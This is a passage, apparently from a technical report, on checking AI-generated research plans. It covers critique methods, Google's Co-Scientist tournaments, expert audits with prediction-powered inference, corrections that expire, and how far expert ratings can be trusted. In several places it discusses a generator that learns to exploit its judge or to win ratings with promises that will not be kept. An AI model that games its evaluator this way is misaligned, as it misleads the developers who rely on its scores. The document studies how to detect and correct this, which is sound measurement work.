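Researchers have tested organised criticism on people who make plans and decisions. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival proposal on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in earlier research both techniques improved group performance compared with expert-based approaches without conflict.

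Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the three approaches among middle managers working on strategic plans. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than seeking consensus, but the managers accepted those decisions less readily. Even when an AI generated the chosen plan, the people who have to carry it out might resent criticism of it.

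A premortem starts from the assumption that the plan has already failed. In *Performing a project premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a leader telling the team that the project "has failed spectacularly", and each member then writing down reasons for the failure. The technique is popular, but *The premortem*, an online review of the research, calls the academic literature thin. It notes that the one study Klein cites, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), found that people produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined an outcome as certain. Klein's article describes this result as a better ability to identify reasons correctly, but the study did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

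The same review describes a more demanding experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They randomly assigned 101 programme managers and engineers to teams that used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the exercise. Of these studies, this one is the closest to what a critic of AI plans has to do.

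Finding more risks does not guarantee a better outcome. In an experiment in *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the premortem, 52 army cadets planned and carried out six field exercises in teams. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than those that used the standard military review, and they took no longer. But when 72 people reviewed plans for an engineering task, the premortem did not produce significantly more reasons or solutions than imagining the worst case. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results or pursued their own goals. The premortem made participants less confident, but they also blamed imagined failures more on outside causes such as bad luck, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results.

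These findings support the rule that an upheld objection must have consequences, because people too can identify problems and then do nothing about them. They are weaker evidence that a critic model will find real flaws. People probably benefit partly because they are given permission to say what they would otherwise hold back out of politeness, and this doesn't apply to a model working alone. The plans in these experiments also had not been selected for their ability to please a judge.

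### Critique and tournaments in Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses and experiments, critiques its proposals as it searches for better ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0, that write, review, rank and refine proposals. The reviewing agent quickly discards obviously flawed proposals, then checks the rest against the literature. In a "deep verification" review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and checks each one separately. If one is wrong, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it.

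Co-Scientist ranks proposals in a tournament that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. Each proposal starts at 1,200 and gains or loses points when a model compares it with another proposal. The model compares top-ranked proposals through debates of several turns and lower-ranked ones in a single turn, so Co-Scientist too directs most of its criticism at those near the top.

Experiments that removed or changed individual components support some of these choices. The reviewer rated the novelty of published ideas, which by definition were not new, at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. A critic that must cite checkable facts therefore needs a way to check them. There is weaker evidence that the reviews distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. One measure was the probability that a review would rate a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. On a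 dataset the researchers built for this test, feeding back lessons from earlier reviews raised that probability from 0.521 to 0.597. Gemini 2.0 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Unlike the red-team procedure, Co-Scientist sends its criticism back to the agents that write the proposals. That can improve the proposals, but it also teaches the system what its own reviewers accept. Across 203 research goals, later proposals had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. These ratings are a proxy score, however. They come from the same model that writes the proposals, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that they are not based on independent ground truth.

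The experts who had set 11 of the research goals ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three other models without knowing which model had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is within one standard error (about 0.34) of the 2.5 expected from random ordering. The experts also gave it the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say that larger studies are needed to draw reliable conclusions.

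Laboratory tests provided a stronger check on individual proposals. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. In a separate search for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, one of three drugs inhibited growth. The researchers tested no mid-ranked candidates for comparison, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the success came from the criticism, the tournament or the oncologists' choice.

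None of these studies is a controlled test of red-teaming on AI plans that a generator has optimised against a judge. For such a test, researchers would produce many pairs of shortlists with the same optimised generator and red-team one randomly chosen shortlist in each pair. They would then select a plan from each shortlist, and experts would rate the selected plans without knowing which came from red-teamed shortlists.

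## Expert audits: which plans to rescore and how to correct the score

Red-teaming can show that a particular plan would fail, but not how far off the judge's scores are in general. To measure that, a developer can have human experts rescore a sample of plans without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's error on a plan is the judge's score minus the experts' score. Experts also disagree and make mistakes, which limits how precisely any audit can measure this error. What the developer learns depends on which plans the experts rescore.

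### Matching the sample to the question

Suppose a generator has written 2,000 plans, and the judge's scores average 7.9 out of 10. The developer could ask several questions about these scores, and each needs a different sample:

| Question | Plans to audit |
|---|---|
| How far off is the judge on average? | A random sample of all 2,000 plans |
| How good are the plans that someone will use? | The top-ranked plans |
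| Where is the judge weakest? | Plans on which several judges disagree |

A random sample contains too few of the best-scoring plans for experts to learn much about them. If experts rescore 60 random plans, the sample will include, on average, only 1.2 of the top 40.

Auditing only the top plans cannot correct the overall average, because choosing the highest scores favours plans that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge overrates 2,000 plans by 0.8 points on average, giving them a mean of 7.9 when experts would give 7.1. It overrates the top 40 by 2.1, giving them a mean of 9.7 when experts would give 7.6. A developer who audits only the top 40 and subtracts 2.1 from the overall mean gets 5.8, which is 1.3 points too low. Subtracting the overall error of 0.8 from the top plans' mean gives 8.9, which is 1.3 points too high. Even rescoring all 40 top plans wouldn't correct the overall average,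 because experts wouldn't have scored the other 1,960.

Disputed plans are unrepresentative too, because judges tend to make more errors on them than on the rest, as Kohli's panel did.

### One audit for several purposes

A single audit can answer all these questions if every plan has a known chance of selection. The developer divides the plans into groups, decides how many to audit in each, and picks those at random. Here is one way to spend 60 audits, with invented results:

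| Group | Plans | Audited | Chance of selection | Judge's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 40 | 10 | 1 in 4 | 2.1 |
| Disputed plans outside the top 40 | 360 | 18 | 1 in 20 | 1.1 |
| All other plans | 1,600 | 32 | 1 in 50 | 0.7 |

The plain average of the 60 errors is 1.05, which is too high because the audit over-represents the groups with large errors. To correct this, the developer weights each audited plan by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a plan from the top group counts 4 times, a disputed one 20 times, and any other 50 times. The weighted average is (40 × 2.1 + 360 × 1.1 + 1,600 × 0.7) / 2,000, or 0.8.

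This flexibility makes the overall average somewhat less precise. If errors within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error is about 0.43 points, compared with 0.38 for 60 plans drawn at random from all 2,000. The top group's mean error, estimated from ten audits, is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. Weighting cannot correct for a group whose plans had no chance of selection.

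*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats this as two-stage sampling, in which a cheap measurement covers every item and an expensive one covers a subsample. The developer sets each item's chance of selection and therefore knows it, whereas statisticians usually have to guess why some measurements are missing. Knowing these chances keeps the estimate valid even if the judge predicts the experts' scores badly, though the estimate is then less precise.

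### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's scores for all the plans with the experts' scores for a few. In its simplest form, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the calculation is:

corrected mean = judge's mean over all plans − judge's mean error on the audited plans

Suppose experts rescore 60 random plans from the 2,000, and the judge's scores exceed theirs by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The corrected mean is 7.9 − 0.8, or 7.1. The mean error has a standard error of 1.5/√60, or 0.19, so the 95% margin is about 0.4 and the true mean is probably between 6.7 and 7.5. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from auditing only 60 plans, so having the judge score another 20,000 would barely reduce it.

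The method works because random selection makes the audited plans representative of the rest. The developer doesn't need to know whether the judge overrates plans because of their length, confident wording or something else. Without the correction, estimates can be badly wrong. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) computed 95% confidence intervals from a judge's raw scores, and the intervals missed the true mean in all 50 repetitions. Scoring more outputs narrows such an interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

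A developer could also ignore the judge and average the experts' 60 scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 2, their average has a margin of 0.5, and matching the precision of the corrected estimate would take about 107 audits. But if the experts' scores vary less than the judge's errors, with a standard deviation of 1.2, their average has a margin of only 0.3 and the correction makes the estimate less precise. A refined version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ, which can fall to zero if the judge is useless. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than the experts' scores alone.

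The correction applies to the average and not to individual plans. A plan with a score of 9 does not necessarily deserve 8.2.

To estimate the quality of the plans that people will use, a developer with many goals can sample goals instead of plans. Experts rescore the top few plans for a random sample of goals, while the judge scores the top few for every goal. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the same idea to a search engine, estimating what share of the top four results were relevant. With human labels for 30 searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding a judge's verdicts on 60,000 other searches reduced it to 3.50, about the same as labelling 49 searches by hand without using the judge. Adding verdicts on only 3,000 searches reduced the error nearly as much.

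### Why a correction expires

A correction learned on one version of the generator may be wrong for the next, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge credits 90% of the criteria that plans meet and 20% of those they miss. An audit finds that plans from the current version meet 40% of the criteria. The judge gives them 48% (0.9 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%), so the correction is to subtract 8 percentage points.

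| Generator | Criteria truly met | Judge's figure | After the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited version | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| A version that writes better plans | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| A version that has learned to exploit the judge | 40% | 66% | 58% |

The better version's plans miss fewer criteria, so the judge has fewer chances to give undeserved credit and more to withhold deserved credit. The judge now underrates the plans by 4 points, and the old correction makes this worse. In the last row, the judge wrongly credits 50% of the criteria the plans miss, so the score after the old correction rises by 18 points even though the plans are no better than before.

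An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives the correct score for the better version. It uses the judge's two error rates instead of its average error, subtracting the 20% false-credit rate from the judge's figure and dividing by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1. For the better version, this gives (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7, or 80%. For the version that exploits the judge, it gives 66%, which is wrong because the judge's error rates have changed. Chen and colleagues prove that the method is also less precise for large samples. Both methods still need new audits when training may have taught the generator to exploit the judge.

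Dorner and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They graded ten leading models on a multiple-choice test against the answers of Llama 3 70B, 79% of which were correct. This strongly distorted the models' ranking. A model lost credit whenever it correctly answered a question that Llama got wrong, so the judge's error depended on which model it was grading.

### Testing whether an old correction still holds

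Landesberg and Narayan propose a check called the mean transport test. The developer first uses audited outputs from one version of a system to learn a calibration, a rule that predicts an output's gold score from the judge's score and, optionally, the output's length. The developer then applies this rule to outputs from a new version, collects gold scores for 50 to 200 of them, and subtracts the predicted score from each gold score. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the old calibration doesn't carry over to the new version.

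They tested this on 4,961 prompts that people had written to chatbots. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the gold scores in place of experts. The calibration was learned on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and it still worked when they reran that model, changed its instructions or replaced it with a larger one. It failed for a system set up to give confusing, low-quality answers, scoring them 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

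When the test fails for a version, Landesberg and Narayan advise developers either to learn a new calibration from that version's gold scores or to report only the gold scores. By default, they recommend against subtracting 0.31 from the judge-based score, because this would correct only the average. Comparisons between versions may still be sound, since the low-quality system came last even with its inflated score.

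Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the example with 2,000 plans, a test with 50 plans has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 0.6 points. A test with 200 plans has the same chance of detecting an average error of 0.3 points. Errors can also cancel out if the calibration underrates weak plans and overrates strong ones, so the average may be close to zero even though the best-scoring plans are much worse than their scores suggest. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the outputs separately, which would reveal the problem but requires more labels.

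Optimisation also pushes scores above the range of the earlier audit, where the calibration has no data. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of scores falling outside the range as a warning sign, and advise against reporting absolute scores until experts have labelled outputs there. In their experiment, the test caught a deliberately bad system, but they did not include a system trained against the judge, so the result doesn't show how reliably the test would catch one.

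### What it costs to detect a change

A developer may also want to know whether the judge's error is growing as training continues. Suppose experts audit separate random samples from two versions, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change at the usual 5% significance level, each audit needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.5² ≈ 141 plans

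At 45 minutes a plan, this is about 106 hours of expert time for each audit. The cost rises steeply for smaller changes, because halving the change quadruples the number of plans:

| Change in the judge's mean error | Plans per audit | Expert hours per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35 | 26 |
| 0.5 points | 141 | 106 |
| 0.25 points | 565 | 424 |

A large second audit can't always make up for a small first one. If the first covered only 60 plans, no second audit can have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change, because the first result is too uncertain. A developer who expects to compare versions later should therefore make the first audit larger than a one-time correction requires.

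Using the same goals in both audits may reduce the number of plans to rescore. Part of the judge's error probably depends on the goal. For instance, if the rubric for one goal omits an important safety requirement, the judge will tend to overrate every plan for that goal. This part of the error cancels out when the developer compares two plans for the same goal. Each audit then requires 141 × (1 − *r*) plans, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two plans. There is no saving if the errors are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.5, each audit needs only about 71 plans, or 53 hours.

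The developer must keep the reused goals out of training, or the generator may do unusually well on them. It also helps to have the same experts score both versions without knowing which is which, so that a change in the experts' strictness doesn't look like a change in the judge's error.

### How far a judge can stretch expert labels

Kim gives a formula for how many human reviews a developer can save by adding a judge. In the main example, the developer wants an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews would give. If the judge scores 2,000 items and its scores explain 70% of the variance in the human ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. With unlimited judge scores, the developer would still need 60, which is the unexplained 30% of 200.

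This example assumes a good judge, whose scores explain 70% of the variance in the human ratings, which requires a correlation of 0.84. With the correlation of about 0.67 that Doshi and colleagues found for business models, the same formula gives about 115 reviews. A developer has to estimate the correlation from a pilot study, and an overestimate makes the audit too small.

Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for scores that are simply right or wrong. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model is right, using the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. Under this condition, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores, ρ², can't exceed 0.5. The judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), which is therefore no more than 2. No unbiased method that uses the same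 randomly sampled labels and verdicts can do better.

A judge whose accuracy stays the same saves less expert time as the generator improves. Suppose a judge assesses 90% of criteria correctly, both among those a plan meets and among those it misses. If plans meet 50 of 100 criteria, the judge correctly rejects 45 of the 50 missed criteria and wrongly rejects 5 of the 50 met ones. Most of its rejections are correct, and each expert label is worth up to 2.8 labels used without the judge. If plans improve until they meet 90 criteria, the judge correctly rejects 9 of the 10 missed criteria but also wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 met ones. Half of its rejections are now wrong, and each expert label is worth at most 1.6 labels used without the judge.

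Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with experts 90% of the time, or at any other rate below 100%, and still save no expert labels. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, right-or-wrong verdicts could cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and the largest possible cut was often well under half.

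The limit has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four. The proof also assumes that experts label a uniform random sample, so targeted sampling might do slightly better. For research plans, the reduction depends largely on whether judging a plan is easier than writing one. Checking that a plan contains a sample-size calculation is easier than writing a good plan, but predicting whether an untested method will work may be just as hard.

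### Where extra labels help most

Experts should spend more time on the kinds of plan for which the judge predicts their scores badly, but a developer who wants only the overall average loses little by sampling at random. Kim gives an example with 500 items of each of two kinds, in which the judge explains 80% of the variance in experts' scores for one kind and 30% for the other. Matching 200 human reviews takes at least 94 reviews, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, compared with about 101 if both kinds are sampled at the same rate. Even when the judge explained 80% for one kind and only 10% for the other, Kim found savings of at most 12.9%. Oversampling is more useful when the developer also wants to know about a particular group, such as the top-ranked plans.

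Experts can also improve the estimates for individual items, but how much they help depends on why a score is uncertain. Another expert's score won't settle the matter if experts disagree about a plan because it is bold, but a few expert scores help a lot if the judge has too little information about the plan's field to predict what experts would say. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty by estimating how far to trust the judge on each item and adding to that estimate the number of labels the item already has.

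Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, with GPT-5.6 Terra predicting how the labels would divide. Each pair started with up to ten known labels, and the test compared rules for choosing which tenth of the pairs should get more. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertainty from the judge's lack of knowledge removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing those with the most total uncertainty, which also includes human disagreement. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so the more complex method had no clear advantage. For plans, the simple rule might mean sending experts more plans from fields that earlier audits barely covered.

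Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't work as a substitute. In a second experiment, the judge read descriptions of weighted dice and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was so informative that the judge's predictions were almost perfect.

### Correcting the order of the top plans

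*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal how large a bonus it gives to elaborate wording. So a developer who needs only the best few plans, and suspects the judge favours elaborate ones, can't correct the ranking just by fitting a statistical model to those comparisons and subtracting the estimated bonus.

Suppose the comparisons suggest that an elaborate plan deserves 8 and a terse one 6. The elaborate plan may be better by 2 points, or the plans may be equally good and the judge may add a 2-point bonus for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same verdict in every comparison, so more comparisons don't help tell them apart. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that every bonus size fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

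Statistical software will still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that quality is unrelated to elaboration. That is doubtful for research plans, because extra detail often makes them easier to carry out. In the researchers' simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

With at least ten trusted expert labels, the developer can check whether the correction brings the ranking closer to the experts' and use it only if it does. This check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 trials, though Xu and colleagues say the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 6%. Alternatively, the developer can present the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Quality is the same in both, so a consistent preference for one version measures the bias directly.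 For plans, the developer would have to make sure that the elaborate version added no substance.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on short factual answers, built so that quality and elaboration were unrelated. With five cheap judges that favoured elaboration, the share of the true top five answers that the ranking recovered rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. The correction did not help with the strongest judges, which had little of this bias. A judge that passes this test may still have other biases, and the correction can remove only those the developer has measured.

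## How far expert ratings can serve as the gold standard

An expert audit uses the experts' scores as the gold score. But experts who rate a plan that nobody has carried out are making a prediction, just as the judge is, and they can be wrong too. The most direct way to test their ratings is to carry out plans they have already rated and compare the ratings with the results.

### What happened when researchers carried out the plans

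Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using plans from their earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). In the earlier study, 49 researchers proposed new ways of prompting language models, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Each proposal contained a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan, so it was effectively a research plan. Experts rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the agent had written them.

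For the execution study, 43 researchers each carried out one plan. They chose their preferred topics, and the organisers then randomly assigned each of them a plan. Of these plans, 19 came from humans and 24 from the model. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours. They could adjust the experiments but not the core method, and each produced code and a four-page paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the projects, again without knowing the source of the plans.

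| Measure | Human plans, before and after | Change | Model's plans, before and after | Change | *p*-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

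The model's plans lost significantly more points than the human ones on all four measures, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The overall score fell for both groups, perhaps because reviewers were now told to hold the work to the standard of a conference paper. The 1.35-point difference between the groups' drops is therefore better evidence about the model's plans than the full 1.98-point drop in their score.

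The model's plans led the human plans on all four measures before execution but trailed them on all four afterwards. The human plans' leads were not statistically significant when each plan counted once (corrected *p*-values from 0.18 to 0.59). When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human plans were significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. That method overstates the evidence, because several reviews of one project are not independent. The study shows that the model's plans lost their lead, but not that the human plans were better.

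Luck may explain part of the model plans' larger drop. Before execution, the model plans in the execution study averaged 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two sets of model plans in the earlier study. The human plans averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for the earlier study's full set. If these differences were pure luck in the ratings, a fresh round of ratings would have narrowed the gap between the model and human plans by up to 0.8 points without anyone carrying out a plan. More than half of the 1.83-point difference between the drops would still be unexplained.

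Within each group, the early ratings poorly predicted which plans would do well. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for the model's plans and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few plans, though, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.6.

### Why the scores fell

The researchers made about three changes to each plan, such as using newer models or different datasets. One of the model's plans had proposed a dataset that did not exist. Six of the model's 24 plans called for people to evaluate the results, and the researchers switched these to automatic evaluation to save time and money. None of the human plans needed this change. One of the six had impressed a rater by promising an analysis with native speakers of several languages. After the change, a reviewer criticised the project for having no manual evaluation. But leaving out all six plans hardly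 altered the results, and the overall score of the model's remaining plans fell by 2.01 points.

Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for following the plan and identical average scores for code quality, although the researchers spent less time on the model's plans (94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the others).

Si and colleagues think the main reason is that the two groups of experts judged different things. Those who read only the plan often assumed that the method would work. Those who reviewed the finished project could see whether it did, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and badly chosen metrics. This could explain why ratings fell after execution, but not why they fell so much further for the model's plans. Perhaps those plans described larger benefits, so assuming they would work raised their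 ratings more.

The study covered one kind of research and a model from 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current generators.

### Over-optimising the experts

If experts reward promises that nobody will keep, a generator tuned to their ratings will learn to make such promises, and so can over-optimise expert ratings just as it can a judge's scores. This is an inference, because nobody in the execution study trained a generator this way. The model's plans had gone through only mild selection, in which a judge ranked the agent's ideas after duplicates were removed. Si and colleagues chose that judge because it was the best at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones.

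The normal model from the example of 100 plans shows how much could be lost. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with expert ratings at 0.67, as in Doshi and colleagues' study of business models, and expert ratings correlate with results at 0.3. If the judge's scores carry no information about results beyond what expert ratings reflect, they correlate with results at 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.20. Picking the plan with the highest score then achieves 67% of the possible gain in expert ratings but only 20% of the possible gain in results. An expert audit would measure only the gain in expert ratings, so it would miss the larger shortfall in results.

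Experts, like judges, may favour longer text. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research proposals written by AI systems. When the systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. However, some of the extra text was probably useful detail.

### How far experts agree

To measure agreement in the earlier study, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to identify the top and bottom quarters of the plans, then checked these against the other half's scores. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gives 66.0% for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and 71.9% for language-model papers at another, ICLR, in 2024. Reviewers of finished papers can see results, which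 probably makes agreement easier. Even so, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found only modest agreement in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, with two reviewers agreeing on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time.

NeurIPS has twice had independent committees review the same papers. In 2014, the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%) (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they differed on 203 of 882 (23%) (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend.

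The committees agreed least about the top papers. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. This matters for audits because the plans that survive selection rank near the top.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. After adjusting for reviewers who were strict or lenient in general, they found that the quality on which reviewers agreed had a variance of 1.28 on a ten-point scale, and each reviewer's own opinion had a variance of 1.27. The table shows what these figures imply for an audit, taking the opinion that many experts would share as the target:

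| Experts per plan | 95% margin on the plan's score | Correlation with the shared opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.1 points | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.8 points | 0.94 |

One expert is about as noisy as the judge in the first example of 100 plans, so picking one expert's top-rated plan would inflate the winner's rating just as much. Noisy expert ratings also make a judge look worse than it is, because even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.71 with one expert. Plans probably need more raters than the table indicates, since experts agreed less about plans than about papers.

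Adding raters per plan helps a developer decide about a particular plan. It is a poor use of time for measuring the judge's average error, because raters' personal opinions already cancel out across many plans. In the earlier example, each audit needed 141 plans with one rater each to detect a half-point change in that error. With two raters per plan, it would need about 101 plans, or 202 ratings.

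As with a panel of judges, averaging expert ratings does not remove errors that the experts share, such as an assumption that a method will work. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, which would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Unanimity within a committee does not guarantee a correct decision either. In 2021, two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, even though each was unanimous.

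Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which was not significant, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the result suggests that experts are more reliable at screening out weak plans than at ranking the rest.

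### Making the ratings more reliable

Raters should see neither the judge's score nor the name of the system that wrote the plan, but removing the name may not be enough to hide the source. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers flagged 86% of AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of papers. In the earlier study, Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style. Experts in a small test then identified the source 50% of the time, no better than chance. One of the researchers checked every human proposal to confirm that the rewriting had not changed its content.

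Experts should also rate feasibility separately, because overall scores barely reflect it. In the same study, overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility. A general feasibility score may still be too vague. Raters gave the model's plans nearly the same feasibility scores as human ones and evidently did not foresee how often researchers would have to drop the human evaluations. More specific questions might work better, such as whether the datasets exist, who would do each task and what it would cost.

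Rating some plans more than once shows how noisy the ratings are. A developer can send the same plans to several experts to measure how much they disagree, and show each expert a few plans again some weeks later to measure how consistent they are. Having plans from an earlier audit rated again can also show whether the raters have become stricter. As in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the raters should not know which plans are repeats.

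None of these measures can reveal an error that all the experts share. To find such an error, the developer has to carry out some of the plans. As in an expert audit, the sample should be random, perhaps with extra plans from the top of the ranking. Developers can afford only a small sample. The 43 projects took nearly 4,400 hours and about $114,000 in pay, not counting reviews or computing, whereas rating a plan took about half an hour and cost $25. If the drop in score varies between plans with a standard deviation of 2 points, carrying out 20 plans measures the average drop to within about 0.9 points. That is enough to detect a drop like the 1.88 points in the effectiveness of the model's plans, but not a drop of half a point.

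Execution is also an imperfect gold standard because, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes, it mixes the quality of an idea with the skill of the people who implement it. Assigning plans to teams at random keeps differences in skill from favouring one group of plans, and having two teams each carry out the same few plans would show how much the team matters. The final scores in the execution study also came from expert reviewers, who had more information but could still disagree. Where a plan has a measurable goal, such as higher attendance at a clinic, the developer should record that result as well.

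Machine-learning experiments are becoming easier to automate, and *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes recent systems that run them and learn from the results. Past results can also train a model to forecast new ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system based on GPT-4.1 predicted which of two ideas would perform better on benchmarks. It was right 64.4% of the time on language-processing research and beat human experts by a large margin. Such a forecaster could be a useful check alongside expert ratings, as long as it does not also supply the training rewards.

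### When expert preference is a fair target

Many plans are only a starting point for an expert who will revise them. Optimising for what the expert prefers could then be reasonable, since the expert knows which suggestions are useful and can discard the rest. Li and Chen (2026) lend this view some support in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. They argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. They would judge an idea by how far it can still be improved, and at what cost.

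On this view, the execution study was too strict a test. Its researchers had to keep the original method even if early results were poor, whereas in ordinary work they could have changed it after a week. A plan that scored badly as written might still have led an expert to a good result.

However, experts can fix only the flaws they notice. If a plan wins approval by promising an impractical study, the expert may discover the problem only after weeks of work, and training a generator on first impressions does not reward it for making such problems easy to see. The argument is also much weaker if an automated system or a less experienced team will carry out the plan as written. Even experts who revise a plan may like it at first reading without benefiting from it. To test whether higher initial ratings lead to better projects, a developer could give researchers plans from a generator before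 and after tuning on expert ratings, let them revise the plans freely, and have other experts compare the finished projects without knowing which plans they came from.

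## Tracking how proxy and gold scores diverge

Comparing a generator's plans before and after tuning shows whether they improved overall, but it can hide a rise in quality followed by a fall. To find the turning point, a developer has to score plans at several stages of optimisation and plot the proxy and gold scores of the same plans against optimisation pressure. The goals should be the same at every stage, because a harder batch could lower the scores even if the generator hadn't got worse.

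### Measuring pressure without KL divergence

A developer without access to the generator's token probabilities can't calculate its KL divergence, but can plot the scores against the number of candidates compared, revision rounds or training steps.

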